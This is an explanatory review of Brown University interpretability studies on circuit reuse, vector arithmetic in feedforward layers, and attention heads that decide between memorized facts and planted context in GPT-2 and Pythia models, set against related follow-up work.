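# Circuit reuse, vector arithmetic and factual recall in language models: the studies by Merullo, Yu, Eickhoff and Pavlick at Brown University

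## What were these studies trying to find out, and what must a reader know first?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior from its internal parts. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns a text into a score for every possible next word. The numbers in those operations come from training, not from a programmer. Researchers usually pick one narrow behavior and look for the few components that produce it. They call those components and the connections between them a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the largest circuit of the early period, which was found in GPT-2 Small.

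A common objection to this work is that a circuit describes only one task. If a model has a separate circuit for each of the thousands of things it can do, a full catalog of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself, and adding one more would not help explain the model in general. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick addressed this objection in October 2023 in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the circuits for two tasks that look unrelated and found that about 78% of the attention heads (components explained below) were the same.

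Two other papers from that year approach the problem differently. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that language models sometimes recall a fact, such as a country's capital, by adding a vector. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that single attention heads can influence whether a model answers with a fact it memorized or a contradicting statement in its prompt. The objection is much weaker if a small set of such parts recurs.

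Jack Merullo was a doctoral student at Brown University, advised by Ellie Pavlick and Carsten Eickhoff. Qinan Yu was also at Brown, and Eickhoff was affiliated with the University of Tübingen. Pavlick leads Brown's Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. The lab studies how language works in people and in computational models, and what comparing the two can teach, as Pavlick explains in *Ellie Pavlick*, a page on the university's website. A newer Brown faculty page, also titled *Ellie Pavlick*, lists Pavlick as an associate professor and as director of a National Science Foundation institute on AI assistants.

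Merullo and colleagues put the vector arithmetic paper online in May 2023 and published it in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Yu and colleagues published the factual recall paper in December 2023 at EMNLP, another conference in that field. The circuit reuse paper was a spotlight poster in May 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### The residual stream

All the models in these papers are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes which token it is and where it stands. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result back in:

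xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + oᵢ

Here xᵢ is a token's vector before step i, and oᵢ is the output that step i adds. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Written out over all n steps, it is a plain sum:

xₙ = x₀ + o₀ + o₁ + … + oₙ₋₁

So one can take any component of the model and look at exactly what it put into the total.

Attention heads and feedforward layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to that key's token. A third vector, the value, holds the information the head moves from that token. A feedforward layer (also called an FFN or MLP) transforms each token's vector without using the others. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Researchers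 name a head by its layer and its number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

To predict the next token, the model normalizes the final vector at the last token of the prompt and takes its dot product with a stored vector uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. The result, uₜ · xₙ, is that token's logit, the score that the model then converts into a probability. Since xₙ is a sum, step i contributes roughly uₜ · oᵢ to the logit. This share is approximate because normalization rescales the whole sum at once. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for that in GPT-2 Small and got similar results with much more work. A component's share of the Warsaw logit minus its share of the London logit shows whether it favors Warsaw over London. This is a logit difference, and almost every experiment in these papers reports one.

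Researchers can also apply the model's last step to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if it were the final output, and see which token ranks highest. For a question about Poland's capital, repeating this at every layer shows where Warsaw first ranks highest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 as the logit lens, and Merullo and colleagues call it early decoding. It assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Nothing in training forces them to, so gibberish at layer 5 is weak evidence that the model has computed nothing useful by then.

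### Activation patching and path patching

Early decoding shows what a vector resembles, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers intervene. One example uses two prompts that both begin with Matthew and Robert having fun at school. Prompt A ends "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be Matthew. Prompt B ends "Matthew gave a ring to", so the next word should be Robert.

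In activation patching, researchers run the model on A and save the output of a single head. They then run the model on B, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If this shifts the model's answer toward Matthew, the head carries information that matters for the answer. But the test doesn't show how the head affects the answer, because every later component reads the altered residual stream. The head may have raised Matthew's score directly, or it may have changed the input of a later head that raised it.

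Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these cases. It needs a sender (the head under test), a receiver (the later component that the sender may influence) and four runs, or forward passes, of the model:

1. Run the model on A and save the output of every component.
2. Do the same on B.
3. Run B again with the sender's output taken from A. Hold every other attention head at its saved B value, so that none of them can react to the swap. Let only the receiver recompute, and save its new value.
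4. Run B a last time with the sender back to normal and the saved value inserted at the receiver. Everything after the receiver reacts as usual. The change in the logit difference between Matthew and Robert is the sender's effect by way of that receiver.

Pass 3 recomputes the feedforward layers between the two, so a "direct" effect in these papers includes any changes those layers make to the signal.

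Researchers search for a circuit backward from the model's output. They first treat the final residual stream as the receiver and find the heads that write the answer. Those heads then become the receivers, and the researchers look for earlier heads that change the receivers' queries (where they attend) or values (what they carry over). They repeat this step, working toward the input.

Swapping Matthew and Robert in the second prompt gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues instead patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the relevant evidence without replacing it. Effect sizes from the two setups may therefore differ.

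*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single senders and receivers to any set of paths through a network, and added a score for how much of a behavior a proposed set explains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and promotes that token as the next one. On a scale where 0% is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, the simplest account of how they work explained 28.2% of their effect in a two-layer model. A first round of corrections raised this to 48.6%, which is still low for one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field, in a model with no feedforward layers. The paper also warns that an explanation that fits one dataset will not generally fit another.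 This is a more technical form of the objection about task-specific circuits.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a later comparison of models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the field's most widely accepted technique at the time. It also points out the technique's main limitation, which is that path patching alone shows only which heads are important. Researchers must work out what a head does from other evidence, such as where it attends and which tokens its output promotes.

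### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such examples, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains, and the circuit does much the same.

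The model detects the duplicate at the second "John". From there, two duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, instead attend to the word after it, "went", because earlier heads have marked "went" as following "John". Both pairs add a signal to the residual stream indicating that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.

Next comes inhibition. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) work at the last token, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John", pick up the signal there and add it to the last token's vector, where it changes the queries of later heads so that these attend less to John. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the signal encodes the name or its position, and built sentences in which they could flip either one. The resulting logit difference was close to

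2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the opposite name. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. The inhibition heads mostly pass on a pointer, something like "avoid the name in that spot".

In the last step, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, copy a name. They attend from "to" back to the names and raise the score of whatever they attend to. With John inhibited, an average of 0.59 of their attention goes to Mary. A test showed that they copy names in general. The name they attended to was among the five tokens whose scores they raised most over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. (The Brown papers use the term "mover heads" because the heads they describe also copy other words.) Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the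 score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers make the prediction less confident because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The full circuit has 26 heads, though the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This is a form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what fails. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

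Other tests went less well. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit's 26 heads include eight of these "backup" heads. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether performance would fall equally in both. It did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The circuit evidently leaves out some of the ways the model does the task.

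The circuit suggested that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

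The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 Small gets some prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% from 2022 comes from a more lenient measure, which requires only that the model rank the right name above the wrong one, even if it ranks some other word above both.

Wang and colleagues left two large gaps. They looked only briefly at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, and found that some of the heads that directly affected its output did not attend to the names. They also left the feedforward layers out of their explanation. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little damage, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behavior, so they contribute something that an explanation based only on attention heads misses.

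### Word2vec analogies

The vector arithmetic paper is about those feedforward layers, and its central idea predates transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which learns one fixed vector for each word from the words around it, and found that king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, lists other pairs from that work, including France and Paris, and Italy and Rome, where adding about the same vector to each country gives its capital. A transformer has no single fixed vector per word, because every layer adds to the residual stream, but a word2vec analogy also works by addition. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for a feedforward layer whose output, the oᵢ of the first equation, could turn Poland into Warsaw by addition.

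## Does a language model recall a capital city by adding a vector?

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. Merullo and colleagues gave it a prompt containing a question about the capital of Somalia, the answer Mogadishu, and the same question about Poland. They used early decoding to see which token ranked first after each layer. The first 12 layers gave nonsense. Poland ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18, and Warsaw ranked first from layer 19 to the end.

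Merullo and colleagues describe this process in three stages, using terms from programming, where a function such as get_capital(x) takes an argument x and returns an answer. In argument formation, the word the question is about, here Poland, becomes the top token. In function application, the top token switches abruptly from Poland to Warsaw. In saturation, the top token no longer changes. The switch happens inside layer 19. The residual stream still decodes as Poland after the attention heads add their output, but it decodes as Warsaw after the feedforward layer adds its own. They call the feedforward layer's output an o vector.

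The same stages appeared in averages over 248 countries and territories, 1,567 verbs that the model had to put into the past tense, and 200 questions about colored objects, which required capitalizing a color word from the prompt. These averages include only questions that the model answered correctly. The argument's rank improved and then worsened while the answer's improved, so the two curves crossed in an X. Most of the models tested showed this pattern, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters (trained numbers), to BLOOM, with 176 billion. The curves crossed about two-thirds of the way through the model, whatever its depth.

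Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the measurement in GPT-2 Small without a solved example. The country became visible at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10, which confirms the first two stages. The third stage looks different because they plotted probabilities instead of ranks. The capital's probability drops sharply in the last two layers, even though its rank can stay the same. They traced part of this drop to the final layer, which shifts probability toward common words. Suppressing that effect raised the capital's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%.

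### Moving the vector to another prompt

The o vector from the Poland prompt might encode something about Warsaw or the step from any country to its capital. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector from a single prompt and inserted it into prompts with no hint of capitals. One of these repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". An unaltered model continues the pattern with China. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of every feedforward layer from 18 to 23 with the saved vector and checked whether this made Beijing a more likely next word. They ran the same test with vectors for uppercasing and the past tense.

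| Task | Target's average rank | Target ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | about 10th to 3rd | 21.3% | 37% |
| Uppercasing | about 5th at the start | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | about 7th to 3rd | 7.8% | 19% |

The vectors also worked on kinds of words other than those they came from. US state capitals rose in rank from about 17th to 4th, and irregular past tenses from about 6th to 3rd. The irregular past tenses did nearly as well as regular ones, so the past-tense vector does more than add "-ed".

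Adding the vector usually raises the target answer's rank without making it the model's output. The average ranks look better than this typical result because Merullo and colleagues averaged reciprocal ranks, which count first place as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10. A few first places therefore raise the average a lot. If target answers such as Beijing came first 21.3% of the time and the overall average was about 1/3, the average for the remaining cases was only about 1/7.

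Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures on capitals involve countries that appeared rarely in GPT-2 Medium's training data. In most failures the country remained the model's top prediction, but sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Other failures came from how the model splits words into tokens. For example, "Purple" becomes "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector would have to turn "purple" into "Pur", which also begins many other words.

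Another problem is that the transplant both adds the o vector and removes whatever those six feedforward layers would normally have added. Because the comparison was with an unaltered model, some of Beijing's rise could come from the removal. An experiment on uppercasing separates the two effects. GPT-2 Medium answered 41% of the colored-object questions correctly when intact and 4.5% after Merullo and colleagues removed the top third of its feedforward layers. Adding the uppercasing vector in place of those layers raised accuracy to 29.5%, and subtracting it instead lowered accuracy to zero. The vector therefore restored most of the lost accuracy on that task, but the experiment didn't test recall of capital cities.

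The transplant also applies the same vector six times. When Merullo and colleagues replaced only one layer's output, the target rose but did not reach the top, and it rose by about the same amount whichever layer from 18 onward they chose. They infer that the model makes several similar updates in a row. If so, the clean switch at layer 19 is where the combined effect of these updates first changes the ranking.

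They also tried the capitals vector on ordinary questions with no solved example. When asked for the capital of Poland this way, GPT-2 Medium tends to begin a full sentence with "The". Poland still ranks first from layer 18 to layer 22, so argument formation occurs even when the model is about to write something else. Replacing the output of feedforward layers 19 to 23 with the vector raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. Part of that gain may again come from removing the layers' original output, since Lv and colleagues found that the last feedforward layer helps suppress correct answers.

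### When the answer is already in the prompt

Merullo and colleagues call a task abstractive if the model must supply an answer missing from the prompt, and extractive if it can copy the answer from the prompt. When they added "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to the prompt, Warsaw ranked first from layer 16 and Poland never did. The X-shaped pattern also disappeared from the averages. If feedforward layers convert arguments into answers, removing them should hurt abstractive tasks much more than extractive ones.

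The two versions of the colored-object questions differ by a single letter, which allows a close comparison. In the abstractive version, the solved example gives the answer as "Silver", so the model must turn "brown" into "Brown", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In the extractive version, the example gives "silver", and the model only has to copy "brown". Merullo and colleagues removed feedforward layers from the top down. In BLOOM, removing 24 layers (39 billion parameters in all) lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the extractive version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the abstractive one. All six models they tested showed the same trend.

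This is good evidence that late feedforward layers matter more for producing new words than for copying. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the abstractive version tests only whether the model capitalizes a word. Capital cities gave the same trend, but their extractive version is much easier to begin with, since the prompt states the answer. The ablation also can't show how the layers contribute, because removing them would do the same damage whether they add one fixed vector per relation or look up each capital separately.

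### Relations and models where it fails

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the transplant worked well for uppercasing but only weakly for capitals and the past tense. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so different layers might work better in GPT-J. They acknowledge that GPT-J may instead solve these two tasks in a less general way.

All three main tasks are one-to-one. For example, each country has one capital, and each capital belongs to one country. Word2vec analogies often fail for other relations, such as country to language, because several countries share Spanish. Merullo and colleagues therefore decoded GPT-2 Medium layer by layer on six more tasks. In the three that are not one-to-one (animal to category, person to nationality and country to language), the argument hardly rose in the middle layers. Two of the three new one-to-one tasks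 showed the usual pattern. The third, forming noun plurals, mostly did not, so a one-to-one relation is not enough to produce the pattern.

GPT-2 Medium nevertheless named the right nationality 73.2% of the time and the right language 71.2% of the time. It scored much lower on the two new tasks that did show the pattern, with 12.0% for adding "un-" to adjectives and 22.4% for third-person verbs. A model can evidently recall facts well in some other way, without first bringing the argument to the top.

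### Facts that attention extracts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described another way. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model recalled correctly, such as that Apple owns Beats Music. In their account, most of the work happens at the subject's own tokens, before anything reaches the end of the prompt:

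1. Early feedforward layers enrich the vector of the subject's last token with many related facts. In GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron Man" comes to decode as words like "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the right fact out of the subject's vector, and carry it to the last token.

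Geva and colleagues tested the first step by canceling ten consecutive layers' updates to the subject's last token. Canceling early feedforward updates reduced the share of related words among the 50 top-ranked tokens by about 88%, while canceling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. For the third step, they decoded the combined output of each layer's attention heads at the prompt's last token, and the output of each feedforward layer there. The final answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for feedforward output.

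Geva and colleagues describe attention heads that usually carry the already extracted answer, whereas in Merullo and colleagues' account the heads carry only the word "Poland", which a feedforward layer then converts into the name of its capital.

The 31.3% is weaker evidence against vector addition than it seems, because Geva and colleagues counted a layer only if its output, decoded alone, gave the answer. An o vector would fail that test, because the same vector is used for Poland and China and can't decode as both Warsaw and Beijing. Lv and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. The feedforward layer at layer 10 moves the capital ahead of the country, but decoding its output alone gives both words a probability of practically zero.

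Lv and colleagues then split that layer's output into a part they could predict from the layer's inputs, including each attention head's output, and a constant remainder. They compared the remainder with the direction from the country's output vector to the capital's, within the plane those two vectors span. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.946, against 0.361 for the layer's whole output. High similarities are more likely in a plane than in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Still, a constant that points from countries to capitals is very close to an o vector, and Lv and colleagues found it by a different method.

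They also found a head that fits both accounts. Head 9.8 copies the country to the last token, as Merullo and colleagues would expect, but it also raises the scores of some correct capitals, even when its only input is the country's vector before any layer has enriched it.

Merullo and colleagues speculated about how the two processes might fit together, but left testing the idea to future work. In their account, attention heads copy the subject to the last token in either case. If earlier layers have enriched the subject, the heads can carry over the answer. If enrichment was not possible, they carry over the plain subject, which later feedforward layers have to convert into the answer.

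Geva and colleagues' account also has limits. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found that early feedforward layers matter most for recall in the GPT and LLaMA families, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. Disrupting those attention layers had little effect in one of the three tests. They concluded that this test had not suppressed attention strongly enough, and relied on the other two.

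### Where the vectors come from

Merullo's guess about rarely mentioned countries raised the question of how training data shapes these vectors. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, took it up for about two dozen factual relations. For each one they fitted a formula that turns the subject's vector s into the answer's vector:

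o ≈ W s + b

Here o is the vector at the end of the model, which decodes as the answer. The matrix W can stretch and rotate s, and b is a fixed vector. Pure vector addition is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so this test is looser than the transplant. They then used the formula to edit a subject's vector and checked how often the model switched to the intended answer.

The success rate rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in training (a correlation of 0.82). Nearly perfect formulas emerged above about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which had checkpoints from different points in training, how early a relation passed the threshold made little difference. The correlation is consistent with the guess about rare countries, but it compares whole relations,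 not common and rare countries within one relation. Among the exceptions, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although edits with the formula worked only 44% of the time and the pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, asked whether ordinary training could lead a transformer to add such vectors at all. In their model of the data, a task such as "capital of" has a vector a, and a particular item has a vector b at right angles to it. Leaving out noise and unrelated meanings, the question word x and its answer y are

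x = 0.1a + b and y = a + b

Adding a to x gives 1.1a + b, which points in almost the same direction as y. Bu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer trained on question-and-answer sentences learns to retrieve a and add it, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small. When the same transformer is trained on prompts of several solved examples, it mixes b into the task vector, and its error stays above a fixed level.

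The proof rests on strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer, every answer is a single token, the vectors of different tasks are at right angles, and each task has only two items, b and −b. More importantly, the data already have the additive structure, so the proof shows that training can find and use this structure but doesn't explain why real text would produce it. Bu and colleagues claim only to explain some single-token recall tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives additive analogies from a more general structure, in which a representation combines items with the roles they fill. In small models trained on number sequences, subtracting and adding whole sequences led to the right one 99.2% of the time.

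### Vector arithmetic in newer models

In a large model, a word's vector also holds its spelling, grammar and other information, which may be why plain addition often fails. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies like Athens − Greece + China in Llama-2-7b. With the raw vectors, the word nearest the result was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first passed the vectors through the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words, which filters out most other information. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding. Accuracy was again low for relations that are not one-to-one, such as a word to its first letter. The search covered only the words in each task, so the scores are not comparable with those of the transplant, where the answer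 had to rank above the rest of the model's vocabulary. The experiment shows that the vectors have this geometry, but not that Llama uses it to answer questions.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for such a link in questions that need two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birth year. For each type of question, they fitted a single vector that should give the answer's output vector when added to the question word's initial vector. The better this addition fitted, the fewer signs of the intermediate answer they found in Llama 3 (3B) (r² = 0.65). The director's name almost never appeared in the middle layers when the model correctly gave a director's birth year, but the English opposite did appear first when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish. The model may therefore answer some two-step questions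 in a single step.

Chen, Yu and colleagues ran a stricter test in November 2026, reported in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. They transferred a change of subject between prompts, whereas Merullo and colleagues had transferred a relation. They replaced one software product with another in a question about its programming language, recorded how the hidden vectors changed, and added that change to a question about the first product's developer. Then they compared the effect on the answers' scores with the effect of changing the product's name in that second question. In small Qwen and Llama models, the transfer's error was 45% and 49% lower, respectively, than the error from assuming no change. Most of that improvement came from a shift in scores that both questions shared, such as a move toward the new product's developer and away from its programming language, whichever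 of the two the question asked for. For the part specific to each question, the transfer in Llama did 11.4% worse than assuming no change. In the GPT-2 Medium transplant, Merullo and colleagues measured only how far the right answer rose, which would not have revealed such a mismatch.

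## What makes a model repeat its context instead of the fact it memorized?

Copying a correct capital from the prompt gives the same answer as recalling it, so Yu and colleagues used false capitals to tell the two apart. One prompt begins with "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They count an answer containing London as in-context and one containing Warsaw as memorized. Pairing 248 countries and territories (plus six alternative names) with other capitals gave them 62,992 prompts. They ran these on GPT-2 models and on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

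### Frequency and model size

Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each name appears in it. The models gave the memorized answer more often when the country was more common. They also did so when the false city in the context was more common, repeating a planted Beijing less often than a planted Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. The first effect makes sense because frequent mentions give a model more chances to learn the fact, but the paper doesn't explain the second. Larger models gave more memorized answers, up to the largest Pythia model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. This increase appeared first for the most common countries and extended to rarer ones as the models grew.

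In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated these experiments in *Memory vs. Context?* on 31 models, including larger Pythia models and the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of facts, such as an athlete's sport or a book's author. Model size and the share of memorized answers correlated at 0.53 overall. Within Pythia, however, the share for capitals rose from about 39% at 1.4 billion parameters to 64% at 2.8 billion, the largest size in the original study, then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion and 44% at 12 billion.

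The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may learn even rare facts well, or that the general word-frequency list used in place of counts from the Pile may not match Qwen's training data. Qwen3-14B also gave the memorized answer to only about 1% of the prompts, so there was almost no room for an effect of frequency to show.

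That 1% depends heavily on the wording. When they replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and did the same for other countries, Qwen3-14B favored the memorized capital in 95% of cases, up from 0% on the same sample. (The paper's abstract gives the largest such swing as 80 points, but its results give 95.) GPT-2 models moved by at most 16 points. Adding an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. The trend toward memory in larger models is therefore an average for one form of question, and a change of wording can outweigh it.

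### Finding and scaling a memory head

To find out which parts of a model tip the balance, Yu and colleagues used head attribution, which calculates a separate logit difference for each head. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads. At the last token, each head produces a short vector r. Multiplying r by the head's own slice W of the layer's output matrix gives the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. With u as a city's stored output vector, the head's logit difference is

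u(Warsaw) · Wr − u(London) · Wr

A positive result means the head favors the memorized answer. They ran this test on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from context. Heads that consistently favored one kind of answer became candidates for "memory heads" or "in-context heads".

Next they multiplied the value vectors of each candidate head by a number α. A head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so this multiplies its whole contribution by α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the contribution, and a negative number reverses it. The strongest result came from head 15.7 with a negative α, which the paper gives as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another. Across all the prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract), and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The intervention also removed the frequency effects, so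 common and rare countries gave nearly the same results.

Yu and colleagues equate this intervention with modifying 0.00001% of the model's parameters. That would be 140 of its 1.4 billion parameters, close to the 128 numbers in one of this head's value vectors. But value vectors are not parameters, since the model computes a new one for every token, and the intervention changes no weights. The head has about a million weights, roughly 0.07% of the model.

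Getting the model to give the memorized answer was much harder. Scaling up the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%, and scaling down the in-context head did no better. The paper suggests that changing attention may not be enough because feedforward layers also help recall facts.

### Losing the fact or copying the sentence

The outputs don't fit very well with the simplest interpretation, which is that head 15.7 supplies Warsaw, so reversing it leaves London as the only candidate. Before the intervention, 31% of answers contained neither city, and most of these repeated the country's name. For example, Pythia-1.4b answered that Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda. Even if every memorized answer had become an in-context one, at least 17 of the 60 percentage points gained must have come from answers with neither city, where there was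 no memorized capital to suppress.

The intervention also raised the number of outputs that opened with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440, or from 13% to 91% of the total. Of these 57,440 outputs, 92% went on to give the planted city, and those answers make up about 97% of all in-context answers after the intervention. Once the model has written that opening, the same words appear earlier in the prompt, followed by the false city, and induction heads continue repeated patterns of this kind. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the memory head down strengthens copying, but they left testing this to later experiments.

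They also examined the head's weights by splitting the matrix that determines what the head writes into separate directions and decoding each one into a list of words. Many of the lists contained place names, such as "Greece" and "Athens", while the lists for a comparison head showed no clear theme. This links head 15.7 to geography, but the decomposition can't show whether the head raises or lowers the scores of these words, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Scaling another head, 11.11, had a similar effect, although its weights had no such clear interpretation.

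Using the same heads and values of α did not work on COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts from many fields. Both memorized and in-context answers became less common, and more outputs contained neither. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that head 15.7 handles one subject area. The result also counts against the idea that reversing the head triggers copying in general. However, COUNTERFACT prompts word the statement and the final query differently. One states that Apple A5 "is developed by" Google and then ends with "is created by", so copying the earlier sentence word for word is less likely to help.

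Fouilhé and colleagues changed the planted sentence to say that the capital is *not* London, and negated other pairs the same way. Pythia-160M still favored the planted city over the true capital 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not". Adding "not" lowered the share from 47% to 27% in Pythia-1.4b and from 51% to 9% in Pythia-12B. The smallest model evidently copies the city whatever the sentence means, and the larger ones do so less. Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat the head intervention.

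Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this tendency contextual entrainment. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, any word in the prompt became more likely to be the next word, even a single random word such as "Promotion" placed before an unrelated question. The word's probability was often below one in a thousand at first and could rise 10- to 100-fold. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning matters too. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models, and it was weaker in larger models. Niu and colleagues linked the effect to 3–10% of attention heads, and Liu and Chu to 2–4%. Even 2% of a thousand heads is 20, so a single head is unlikely to control all copying from the prompt.

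### Heads that lower the planted answer

Head attribution also subtracts one city's score from the other's, so a head that raises Warsaw and a head that lowers London can get the same result. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked at the two scores separately. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" followed by the same sentence without the company's name. GPT-2 Small ranked the answer given in the prompt above the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

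Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the planted answer. Wang and colleagues had found both in the circuit for indirect object identification, as negative name movers. Here they attend to "Google" and lower its score, but do little to raise "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the planted word by five, the true answer won in 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised the true answer's share from 30% to 50%. The Brown intervention had gained only a few points toward the true answer. The difference may come from the wider range of topics, the form of the prompts or the narrower change to attention.

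Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b might work in a similar way. If it normally lowers the scores of words it finds in the prompt, a negative α would make it raise those scores, and the model would start copying from the planted sentence. Scaling the head up would then favor the true capital only by lowering the false one's score. Nobody has shown this for 15.7, but researchers could test it by measuring where the head attends and how it affects each city's score separately.

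A June 2025 replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, shows how much these results depend on the prompts. Even without the planted sentence, GPT-2 Small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original statements. After filtering the data again, the researchers confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only one head that strongly favored the planted answer. Turning it off, or boosting the two heads that most favored the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads share this role in Llama, or head attribution misses the heads responsible.

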